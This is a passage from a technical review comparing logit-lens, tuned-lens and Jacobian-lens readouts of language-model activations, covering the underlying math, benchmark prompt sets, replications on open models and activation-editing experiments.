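$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{total}}^2 = \epsilon_{\mathrm{lin}}^2 + \|W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f]\|_F^2,$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{lin}}^2$ is the average squared error of the best linear readout and the second term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The first term has the units of the output squared. The second has the units of the output squared divided by the activation squared. If a researcher recorded every activation in units ten times smaller, the second term would fall by a factor of 100 and the first would stay the same, although nothing in the model had changed.

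The two terms are in the same units only if the matrix difference $D = W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f]$ is weighted by the covariance of the activations, as in $\mathrm{tr}(D\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,D^{\top})$. In the Laplace example, the best line has an average squared error of 432. Using a slope of 6 instead of 12 adds $6^2 \cdot 2 = 72$, and the total of 504 matches a direct calculation. The published formula leaves out the variance of 2 and gives $432 + 36 = 468$. The reported decline with depth may well remain after the correction, but the sizes of the two contributions can't be compared without it.

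### Correlation through other positions

The proof in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* treats the average of the present and later final activations as a function of one activation, $h_{\ell,t}$. In a transformer, this average also depends on information that later attention layers bring in from other positions. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, includes that dependence.

Let $h$ be a component of the activation that the readout takes as its input, and let $c$ be a component of the activation at another position in the same layer. Both are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, their correlation is $r$, and the output is

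$$y = a\,h + b\,c.$$

Backpropagation differentiates with respect to $h$ while $c$ stays fixed. The derivative is $a$ in every context, so the average is also $a$. The fitted slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(ah + bc,\;h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = a + b\,r.$$

The extra term $br$ is the effect of $c$, which the fit attributes to $h$ to the extent that $h$ predicts $c$.

With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, the average derivative is 0, because setting $h$ to any value leaves $y$ unchanged. The fitted slope is 0.8, and the trained readout explains 64 percent of the variance of $y$, the most that any readout of $h$ alone could explain. More training data would not remove the gap between the derivative and the slope, since the slope converges to 0.8.

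Something similar could happen with the prompt about the fourth planet from the Sun. Suppose the activation at "Sun" represents Mars, and a late attention layer copies this information to "is", where the model turns it into "red". The middle-layer activation at "is" might already contain a faint trace of the planet's identity that no later layer uses. The content at "Sun" corresponds to $c$, and the trace at "is" to $h$. A trained readout at "is" would use the trace to predict "red", but deleting the trace would leave the model's answer unchanged.

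The trained readout can also make the opposite error, giving no weight to a component that the model uses in every context. With $a = 1$, $b = -1.25$ and $r = 0.8$, the fitted slope is $1 - 1 = 0$, although raising $h$ by one raises $y$ by one.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens's objective as correlational rather than causal, and these examples make that distinction exact. The fitted slope is the expected difference in $y$ between two contexts whose values of $h$ naturally differ by one. The derivative is the change in $y$ when someone raises $h$ by one and leaves the other positions unchanged. The two are equal when $br = 0$.

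Stein's lemma has not failed here. It applies to the conditional average of $y$ given $h$, which is $(a+br)h$ and has the slope $a + br$. The J-lens never differentiates this conditional average. It differentiates the network itself, with the other activations in the layer held in place. The equality in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* therefore concerns a derivative that the J-lens does not compute, unless the other positions are irrelevant. When $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian vectors, the full relation is

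$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The last term is zero if the other positions have no average effect on the output, or if $h$ carries no linear information about them. Neither condition is likely to hold in the middle layers, because all positions come from the same text and earlier attention layers have mixed their contents. After the last attention layer, the output at a position depends only on that position, so the term is zero for a readout with the same target as the tuned lens.

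The problem comes from relying on the variation in activations that natural text produces, not from fitting itself. A researcher could instead add random noise to $h$, run the remaining layers, and fit the output to the noise rather than to the activation. Because the noise is independent of $c$, the fitted slope would be $a$. If the noise is Gaussian, Stein's lemma applies to it whatever the distribution of the activations, so the fit equals the average derivative at the perturbed activations.

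### A measured gap between prediction and effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a closely related result. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands of learned ones. Researchers often find the direction for a behaviour by looking for correlations and then use it to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues compare the change that a linear probe predicts for an intervention with the average effect that the model's derivatives predict. They split the difference into three terms:

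- The Stein residual compares the slope fitted across prompts with the average local slope. It is the gap from the Laplace example.
- The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's score varies together with something that the intervention leaves alone. In the simplified model above, this is $br$.
- The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the intervention and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero when a researcher adds the same vector to every activation, but ablation removes a different amount in each prompt.

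In one of their examples, the case $r = 1$, two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

The gap was large in the four models tested (GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B). For directions selected by a feature-importance method, the derivative-based effect was typically only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's coefficient. The two causes of the gap, the Stein residual and the omitted-variable term, were each typically about 40 to 90 percent of the coefficient's size.

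Guo and colleagues then checked both predictions against interventions. For small pushes along a direction, the median ratio of the measured effect to the derivative's prediction was 1.00 in every model, while the probe's coefficients were more than 100 times too large. When they removed a single feature entirely, the derivative at that prompt predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe. The probe scored low partly because some features were inactive at the only position it reads, so it predicted no change, which they counted as wrong.

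These numbers probably overstate the gap between a tuned lens and the J-lens. Each probe uses the score of only one feature, so the omitted variables include everything else in the same activation. A tuned lens uses the whole activation at its position and omits only the other positions. The derivatives also came from groups of similar prompts, whereas the J-lens averages over unrelated texts. Still, the study shows that both sources of error can be large in real models, and that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

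Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If natural activations never vary along some direction, no statistic of those activations and their outputs can determine the effect of pushing activations along it. With $r = 1$ in the simplified model, the data determine only the sum $a + b$. If $r$ is below 1, fitting $y$ to $h$ and $c$ together would recover $a$ and $b$ separately. In a language model, that would mean fitting to every coordinate at every relevant position, and many of these coordinates are almost redundant. Differentiating the network avoids the problem because the network's weights specify how it responds even to activations that never occur.

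### What averaging removes

In an average derivative, slopes of opposite sign can cancel, as they did for the product $x_1x_2$ earlier. If $y = g\,h$ and $g$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, independently of $h$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ averages to zero even though $y$ depends on $h$. A model might behave this way if an earlier part of the prompt reverses the meaning of what follows. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* gives the example of a prompt announcing that today is opposite day.

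Fitting doesn't solve this problem. The covariance of $gh$ with $h$ is also zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel. No single matrix used for all contexts can represent a product of two quantities. If $g$ is $+1$ in three quarters of contexts and $-1$ in the rest, both methods give a slope of 0.5, which is half the effect in any one context.

Cancellation also makes the J-lens useful. If a push along the Mars direction raises the score of "Mars" by 0.3 in each of 100 contexts, and raises a different other word by 1 in each, then the average score is 0.3 for "Mars" and 0.01 for each of the other words. "Mars" ranks first, although it is not the largest effect in any single context. The same averaging removes the evidence that the model uses the Mars direction to reach "red" in the planet prompt.

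*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers a different explanation of why the J-lens shows the concept itself. It argues that linear regression picks up associated concepts that later layers will compute, whereas an infinitesimal push is too small to set off further processing, so the output reflects only what the activation contains. The claim about regression is plausible, but the small size of the push can't be the whole explanation, because a derivative passes through any processing that is already active in the context. Hernandez and colleagues relied on this when they used Jacobians to map subjects to their attributes. Much of the effect that the review attributes to the small push comes from averaging over unrelated contexts, in which different processing is active.

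Small pushes can also miss effects that the model relies on. Let $h$ be 1 at the one percent of positions where a concept is present and 0 elsewhere, and let a later layer's output be $y = 2\max(0,\,h - \tfrac12)$, which responds only when $h$ is above a threshold. The slope is 2 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent, so the average derivative is 0.02. Deleting the concept where it is present lowers $y$ by 1. The fitted slope is also 1, so it gives the effect of deletion correctly, while the average derivative is 50 times too small. How often real concepts involve such thresholds is an empirical question, but most words are relevant at only a small share of positions, so the J-lens averages mainly over positions where a given concept is absent.

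Averaging can also change the overall structure of a matrix. For example, if half of all contexts transmit only the first of two directions and double it, and the other half do the same with the second, the average is the identity matrix. It transmits both directions unchanged, while each original matrix transmits only one. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves a version of this for matrices of any size. The paper also computes 768 individual Jacobians for each of four open models, from the middle of the model to the last block and one token ahead. The factors by which the average matrix stretches its main directions differ visibly from those of the individual matrices. This shows that the average is not a typical Jacobian, but not whether the difference affects which words rank highest.

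### From squared error to the tuned lens's loss

The tuned lens minimises KL divergence, so the least-squares results do not automatically apply to it. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show what changes. Let the model give the first token the probability $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ and let the readout give it $\sigma(wh)$, without normalisation or bias. The two losses are smallest when

$$\text{squared error: } \mathbb{E}[(wh - y)\,h] = 0, \qquad \text{KL: } \mathbb{E}[(\sigma(wh) - \sigma(y))\,h] = 0.$$

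Whether a map is fitted with squared error or KL divergence, training stops when the remaining error no longer correlates with the activation. That error is a difference in scores for squared error and in probabilities for KL divergence. Neither condition involves the effect of changing $h$, so the argument about other positions applies to both. With $y = c$ and a correlation of 0.8, a numerical solution gives a slope of about 0.74 for the KL fit, compared with 0.8 for squared error, even though the state still has no effect on $y$.

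*Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of more than two outcomes. It analyses a classifier whose inputs are only random mixtures of the Gaussian features that determine the correct probabilities. The classifier's best map under cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a constant, is the least-squares map multiplied by an invertible matrix on the output side. In the two-token example, this matrix is the single number 0.93. Multiplying by an invertible matrix cannot turn a nonzero response into zero, so a direction that receives spurious weight under squared error also receives it under KL divergence. The paper assumes that scores are linear in the features and that there is no normalisation step, so the result is only a guide for a real tuned lens.

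The agreement with the average derivative carries over less well. For $y = h^3$ and a standard normal $h$, least squares and the average derivative both give 3, but the KL-fitted slope is only about 1.2. Once a token is nearly certain, a further rise in its score hardly changes its probability, so the KL loss largely ignores the steep parts of the cubic. Applying Stein's lemma to the KL condition shows what the fit matches instead:

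$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{dh}\,\sigma(wh)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{dh}\,\sigma(y)\right].$$

The KL-fitted readout's output probabilities have the same average slope as the model's. The J-lens instead averages slopes of the final activation, before normalisation and softmax. The two readouts can therefore differ even when the activations are Gaussian and the output depends on no other position.

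Training of a published tuned lens may also stop before the lens reaches its optimum. Chen and colleagues show that gradient descent first learns the directions along which the features vary most, and learns more directions as training continues. The tuned lens starts at the identity and trains for 250 steps. If its optimiser behaves similarly, its matrix may still be close to the identity along directions with little variance, where the tuned lens would read activations much as the logit lens does.

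## Tests that compare what the readouts show

If the theory is right, a trained readout should mostly show whatever helps predict the output, while a derivative readout should mostly show the concept that the activation holds. Gurnee and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens to the same activations. The J-lens was best at finding intermediate concepts and the tuned lens was worst. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network.

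### The planet prompt, layer by layer

On the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the top word in the J-lens was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

These layer numbers appear to be percentages of the model's depth. Barez and colleagues give the J-lens's most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as about 38 to 92 percent of depth, and Gurnee and colleagues give the same range in layers. The tuned lens therefore showed the final answer before the model was halfway through its layers.

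Gurnee and colleagues describe this as skipping to the output. They say this happens because the activation already indicates what kind of word the answer will be, and the tuned lens then shows the most likely word of that kind at every layer. "Mars" appeared in the tuned lens's list at some layers, but ranked below the likely outputs.

The example is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the activation at layer 38 might already carry "red" in a form that the tuned lens can read but the J-lens can't. A prompt about the eighth planet would help distinguish these possibilities. If the tuned lens still showed "red" at layer 38, it would be reflecting only the category of the answer. If it showed "blue", the activation would already hold something specific to the planet. The bias term alone can't account for "red", because it is the same for every prompt and the tuned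 lens showed other words elsewhere.

The comparison included five more prompts. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, the J-lens and the logit lens both showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. The J-lens showed a coherent series of concepts for the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and for a face drawn in text characters, while the logit lens showed mostly noise. The tuned lens showed the next letter of the protein sequence, and it showed whitespace for the face and for a line of poetry. Gurnee and colleagues chose the six prompts to illustrate the failings of the other two lenses, so the examples can't show how common those failings are.

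### Six sets of prompts

To measure that, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt should require the model to compute a known intermediate concept, which is always a single-token word. They chose one position in each prompt at which to look for that word.

The table gives an example of each kind. Five come from *R-lens*, an Alignment Forum post that tested a variant of the J-lens on similar prompts. The arithmetic example comes from *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

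| Set | What the model has to work out | Example | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | A fact that leads to the answer | "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" | Japan |
| Multilingual | The English word for a concept in another language | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" | small |
| Order of operations | A partial result | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven |
| Association | An unnamed theme | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up phones | fame |
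| Poetry | A word that will complete the rhyme | "A wagging tail came bounding through the fog," | dog |
| Typo | The correct spelling | "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant" | restaurant |

A lens recovers an intermediate at $k$ if the word is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates that the lens recovers at $k$. To get one number for each set, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

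The logarithm gives most of the weight to the top of the list. If $r$ is the best rank that an intermediate reaches at any layer, and the curve runs from $k = 1$ to $k = K$, that intermediate contributes

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

to the average, or zero if $r$ is above $K$. With $K = 1{,}000$, for example, a best rank of 2 gives 0.90, a rank of 10 gives 0.67 and a rank of 100 gives 0.33.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored below the logit lens and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. Gurnee and colleagues report that, in their experience, the tuned lens gave no useful signal beyond the other two. They still recommend the logit lens, which captures much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers.

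### How fair the comparison is

The prompt sets never count the model's answer as a correct readout, which puts a lens trained to show the answer at a disadvantage, but the scoring formula limits the effect. If "red" always ranked first and "Mars" second, the tuned lens would still score 0.90 with $K = 1{,}000$. If it ranked ten colours above "Mars", it would score 0.65. Excluding the answer could therefore lower the tuned lens's position in a close ranking, but it can't explain a score near zero.

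The choice of position explains more, because in the association and poetry sets the next token at the chosen position is a period or a newline. A lens that predicts the next token accurately will rank punctuation and other plausible next tokens highest. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a method biased towards the next token is unlikely to do well there. These two results mostly reflect the tuned lens's training target, so they are weak evidence against fitting as a method. A map fitted to words further ahead might recover "dog" or "fame" much more often.

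The J-lens's average includes effects on all later positions, so it doesn't have this disadvantage. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, this also explains most of its lead over the logit lens. The other four sets compare the J-lens and the tuned lens better, but the two lenses still differ in target there.

Scoring at any layer favors a lens whose list changes between layers. A lens that shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn has several chances to include the intermediate, while one that shows nearly the same list at every layer has only one. The test should reward changes that follow the model's computation, but it also rewards noise. If a lens returned random words from a vocabulary of 50,000 at each of 60 layers, the intermediate would be in the top 10 at some layer only 1.2 percent of the time, but in the top 1,000 about 70 percent of the time. A lens that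 repeated one random list at every layer would reach only 2 percent at $k = 1{,}000$. Real noise is less varied, since the same fragments tend to recur, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

The same rule favors a lens that shows the intermediate at only a few layers. If "Mars" reached rank 8 at 5 of 60 layers, the lens would get full credit at $k = 10$. *R-lens* instead averages pass@10 over layers, so the lens would score 5/60, or about 8 percent. Since the tuned lens sometimes showed "Mars" at lower ranks, averaging over layers might well have lowered its score further.

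Scoring at any layer may also understate the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda points out that an intermediate often remains in the activation until the late layers, where the logit lens works well. Both lenses then get credit for the same word, even if the J-lens showed it many layers earlier. That difference could matter a great deal to someone trying to follow a computation step by step.

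A more basic problem is that the researchers decide in advance what the model should be computing. A model could continue the couplet about the fog without planning to rhyme it with "dog", and "dog" could still appear in a readout because the line mentions a wagging tail. For two of its sets, multihop and multilingual, *R-lens* kept only questions that the model answered correctly, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model reached it through the expected intermediate. Interventions give better evidence. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, changes along J-lens vectors affected the output more than changes along the other lenses' vectors.

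Nanda raises a separate doubt about the multilingual set. The English word for a concept and its translation probably have similar directions in the unembedding. If English tokens also have longer unembedding rows, perhaps because they are more common, their scores will vary more and reach the top of a list more often. A lens could then show "small" in a Spanish sentence even if the model's representation of the idea isn't specific to any language. All three lenses use the same unembedding, so this affects how to interpret the multilingual scores more than how the lenses rank.

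### Agreement with the next token

At every layer, Gurnee and colleagues also compared each lens's output with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the closest at every layer. The J-lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network.

They regard the J-lens's poor result as "a feature rather than a defect", since the method is not meant to predict the output. This is reasonable. The tuned lens's better result is likewise little evidence that it is the better lens for other purposes, because it is trained to minimise the quantity being measured, KL divergence from the final distribution.

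KL divergence also depends on how confident a readout is. In the earlier example, the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "blue" 0.2. A readout that gives each word 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits. A readout that gives "red" 0.999 and "blue" 0.001 has a higher divergence, 1.27 bits, even though it ranks "red" first, as the model does, and the other readout ranks the two words equally. The J-lens has no step that adjusts its confidence to match the model's. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and how often each lens's top token matched the model's.

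A readout can even lower its divergence without using the activation. If $\bar p$ is the average of the model's distributions over many texts and $q$ is a fixed distribution that a readout gives every time, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. The best fixed readout therefore gives each token its average probability, so it ranks common words and punctuation highest and contains no information about any particular prompt.

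In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the bias term. Better next-token agreement in these layers is therefore not evidence that the tuned lens extracts more information from the activation.

### Where the lenses agree with each other

In a third test, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses with one another rather than with a known concept or the model's output. They first computed the cosine similarity between two lenses' vectors for each token, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and averaged it over the vocabulary. They then compared the lenses' readouts on ordinary text, using the share of positions where two lenses had the same top token and a symmetric version of KL divergence.

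| Layers | Directions of the lens vectors | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned lens similar, at about 0.9; J-lens nearly at right angles to both | Almost no agreement on the top token between any two lenses |
| About 38–58 | J-lens and logit lens rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | J-lens and logit lens still far apart |
| About 62–92 | No separate figure reported | J-lens and logit lens converge; tuned lens stays apart |
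| Last few | All approach 1 | All three agree |

In the first row, the logit and tuned lenses can have similar vectors but almost never agree on the top token because the vectors reflect only the tuned lens's matrix, while its readout also includes the bias. The J-lens vectors differ from both because at these depths they lie in a low-rank subspace, so the whole vocabulary shares relatively few directions. Many unrelated words would then have similar lens vectors, which could help explain why the J-lens is noisy in early layers.

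Between layers 38 and 58, the J-lens and logit-lens vectors become much more similar, but the readouts remain different. Even at a cosine of 0.7, about half of a vector's squared length is at right angles to the other vector. The activation may have a large component in that part, and because each readout ranks tens of thousands of tokens, a modest change in the scores is enough to reorder the list. These are also the layers where the J-lens most often finds intermediates that the logit lens misses, so the difference between their vectors seems to be useful.

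From layer 62 onwards, the J-lens and the logit lens increasingly show the same words, while the tuned lens shows different ones. This is the best evidence that "red" on the planet prompt was not an isolated case, because the measurements come from ordinary text rather than prompts chosen to make the tuned lens fail. But they show only that the tuned lens differs from the other two. That it continues to show the eventual output is an inference from this difference and its high next-token agreement.

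### Replications on open models

Researchers have repeated parts of these tests on open models, but *The Jacobian lens*, *JLence*, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and a LessWrong post on GPT-2 all leave out the tuned lens. Their results can confirm or challenge the J-lens's lead over the logit lens, but the evidence that the tuned lens ranks last still comes from Gurnee and colleagues' own tests.

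*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, comes closest to repeating the main comparison. It applies a lens fitted on 100 prompts to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run in a web browser, and uses the six published prompt sets. Each score is the area under the pass@k curve, computed from the best rank over 23 layers.

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
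| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again scores higher than the logit lens on all six sets, although the margins on association and poetry are tiny. The results differ from the original on two sets. On multihop, the J-lens scores twice as high as the logit lens, up from a modest lead in the larger model, and on poetry its substantial lead has almost disappeared. The tutorial suggests that association and poetry are too hard for such a small model. If so, even a perfect lens would score poorly on them, because the model never computes the expected concept.

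The gain was concentrated in the middle of the model. At layer 17 of 24, the J-lens ranked the intermediate higher than the logit lens did in about 60 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent in the early layers.

The tutorial's main example also shows that a readout can easily look like reasoning. The prompt is French for "the season after summer is", and the correct continuation is "automne". Around layers 16 and 17, the J-lens put the English words "season" and "summer" near the top of its list, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. The model needed both concepts for the right answer, but the two words are also translations of words already in the prompt. The model then failed to reach the right answer, giving "année" ("year") a probability of 0.67 and "automne" only 0.02.

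*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* ran the six tasks on Qwen3-8B and scored concepts and next tokens separately. For concepts, it counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate was among the J-lens's top ten tokens. The averages ranged from 4.7 for association to 40.1 for multilingual, but the counts can't be compared directly across tasks because longer prompts have more positions. For next tokens, it counted the consecutive layers, ending at the top of the model, at which the J-lens ranked the actual next token first. The average was 0.94, so the standard J-lens usually did not rank that token first until the very end. This agrees with the original finding that the J-lens is a poor next-token predictor.

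Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two researchers he mentors replicated some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. A lens fitted on four prompts for a 397-billion-parameter model also seemed to do reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly. Nanda warns that the model must be able to answer the test questions without writing out its reasoning.

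Several reports each give a single example. *J-Space* found that, on a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 of the Gemma model, at least five layers earlier than in the logit lens, and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. *JLence* used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" ranked first in the J-lens at layer 6, and "Paris" ranked between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13. "Paris" did not appear in the logit lens until about layer 22.

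The early "Paris" in the Eiffel Tower example is hard to interpret. It is the answer, so it resembles the early "red" that Gurnee and colleagues count against the tuned lens. The tower is also in Paris, so the model could link the two directly without going through France. The early answer could mean that the model has already computed it, that the words are strongly associated, or that the lens favours likely outputs, and a readout alone isn't enough to determine which.

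*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. In one model, prompted to think of a sport without naming it, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at layer 42, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments with probabilities of about 0.001. In another looped model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly, and the J-lens only strengthened it. The paper selected these readouts as characteristic of each model. They suggest that the J-lens helps most when a model's intermediate activations are far from the form that its unembedding normally receives.

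Results on next-token agreement vary more between models. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens led, with 10.7 percent agreement at layer 19 compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. The J-lens also led in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, but the logit lens led in the late layers. The J-lens came last in the original test, but that test used different models and fitting data, and it ranked the lenses by KL divergence, which also penalises misplaced confidence.

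The LessWrong post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on two sizes of GPT-2. It compares how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

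This contradicts the original paper less than the word "failed" suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, and the post includes no search for intermediate concepts. The logit lens is also unusually strong on GPT-2, where, as the post notes, Belrose and colleagues had already observed that it works reasonably well.

At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens's scores for each of the next five tokens were about 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens's, a factor of several thousand in probability. The J-lens might be expected to do better, because it averages effects on later tokens. However, it averages over many later positions rather than the next five. The gap may also partly reflect poorly calibrated confidence, because the score depends on exact probabilities. Still, the result suggests that a J-lens list is not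 a reliable forecast of the words that will follow.

The post also shows that an uninformative readout can get a good rank score. After its author removed all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top tokens were drawn from only nine, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the correct next token, so the lens scored well even though its top tokens reflected little of what distinguished one prompt from another.

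## Tests that change the activation and watch the output

To test whether a model relies on what a readout shows, researchers have to edit the activation while the model runs. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens in 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues for all three lenses in 2026.

### Directions that matter to the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues asked whether the directions that most affect the tuned lens also affect the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, relies on ablation, which removes an activation's component along one direction. For a unit vector $v$, they replaced the component with its average over a body of text:

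$$h' = h + \langle v,\;\bar h - h\rangle\,v,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. They used the average instead of zero because later layers may depend on a component that hardly varies. If every activation has a component of about 10 along $v$, setting it to zero could disrupt the model even though the component carries no information about the prompt.

The influence of a direction on a function $f$, such as the tuned lens, is how far ablation moves the function's output on average:

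$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(h)\,\|\,f(h'))\big].$$

The test then runs as follows.

1. Search for the unit vector with the greatest influence on the tuned lens.
2. Search for the most influential vector at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Ablate each of these vectors in the model itself, at every position at once, and measure how far the model's final output moves.

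The searches use only the lens, so they can't select directions for their effect on the model's later layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even directions with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

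Another experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in the activation. At one position at a time, the researchers replaced the activation's content along the lens's ten most influential directions with content from a randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's probabilities. The two shifts were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

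These results count against the worst case in the theory, in which a trained readout relies mainly on information that the model ignores. They don't rule out lesser reliance on such information, because the ablations covered all positions at once. If the unused trace of Mars at "is" in the earlier example lies along the same direction as the content at "Sun", ablating that direction everywhere changes the answer and makes the trace seem to affect it. The experiment on single positions avoids this problem, but its similarity measure ignores the size of the shifts.

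Part of the correlation may also come from differences in variance. Ablation removes more from an activation along directions in which activations vary widely, which would tend to disturb both the lens and the model. The directions are not tied to particular words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tuned lens's vector for "Mars" is the direction that the model uses for Mars.

### Exchanging one concept for another

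Gurnee and colleagues edited activations along the lens vectors of particular words. Their ablation sets the component along a lens vector $v$ to zero:

$$h' = h - \frac{\langle v, h\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v.$$

Their other main edit, the coordinate swap, replaces one concept with another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. The researchers replace "spider" with "ant" as follows.

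1. Take the lens vectors $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_t$ for "ant", and make them the columns of a matrix $V$.
2. Compute the coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. These are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation.
3. Exchange the two coordinates, an operation written $\sigma(c)$.
4. Write the result back into the activation:

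$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

5. Do this at every token position over a range of layers, and let the model finish.

After the swap, the model's top answer is "6".

The pseudoinverse separates the contributions of overlapping vectors. For example, suppose the spider vector is $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, the ant vector is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation is $h = (2.3, 0.4, 7)$. The activation contains 2 units of the spider vector and 0.5 of the ant vector, and the 7 represents everything else. Its inner product with the ant vector is 1.7, but 1.2 of that comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse recovers the coordinates 2 and 0.5, and exchanging them gives $(1.7, 1.6, 7)$, which leaves the 7 unchanged.

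The formula simplifies to

$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

so a swap changes little when the activation contains little of either concept. This helps to explain where swaps fail. Gurnee and colleagues inserted one of four countries, months, animals or numbers into prompts that each asked for a different fact about it, such as a country's capital or its main language. They then swapped in another item from the same category. The model gave the new item's answer in 76 of 192 trials. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers, and failures were concentrated where the activation had little of the original concept's lens vector to begin with. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total to 101.

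Some swaps change a decision rather than a fact. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote about "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another prompt, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice of A or B, depending on whether it had been happy or sad with the outcome. Exchanging the lens vectors for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both directions. Nanda found this example particularly convincing because he saw no good reason for the full stop at the end of the prompt to encode "repeat" or "switch" if the model were only predicting the next token there.

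### Intermediates in two-hop questions

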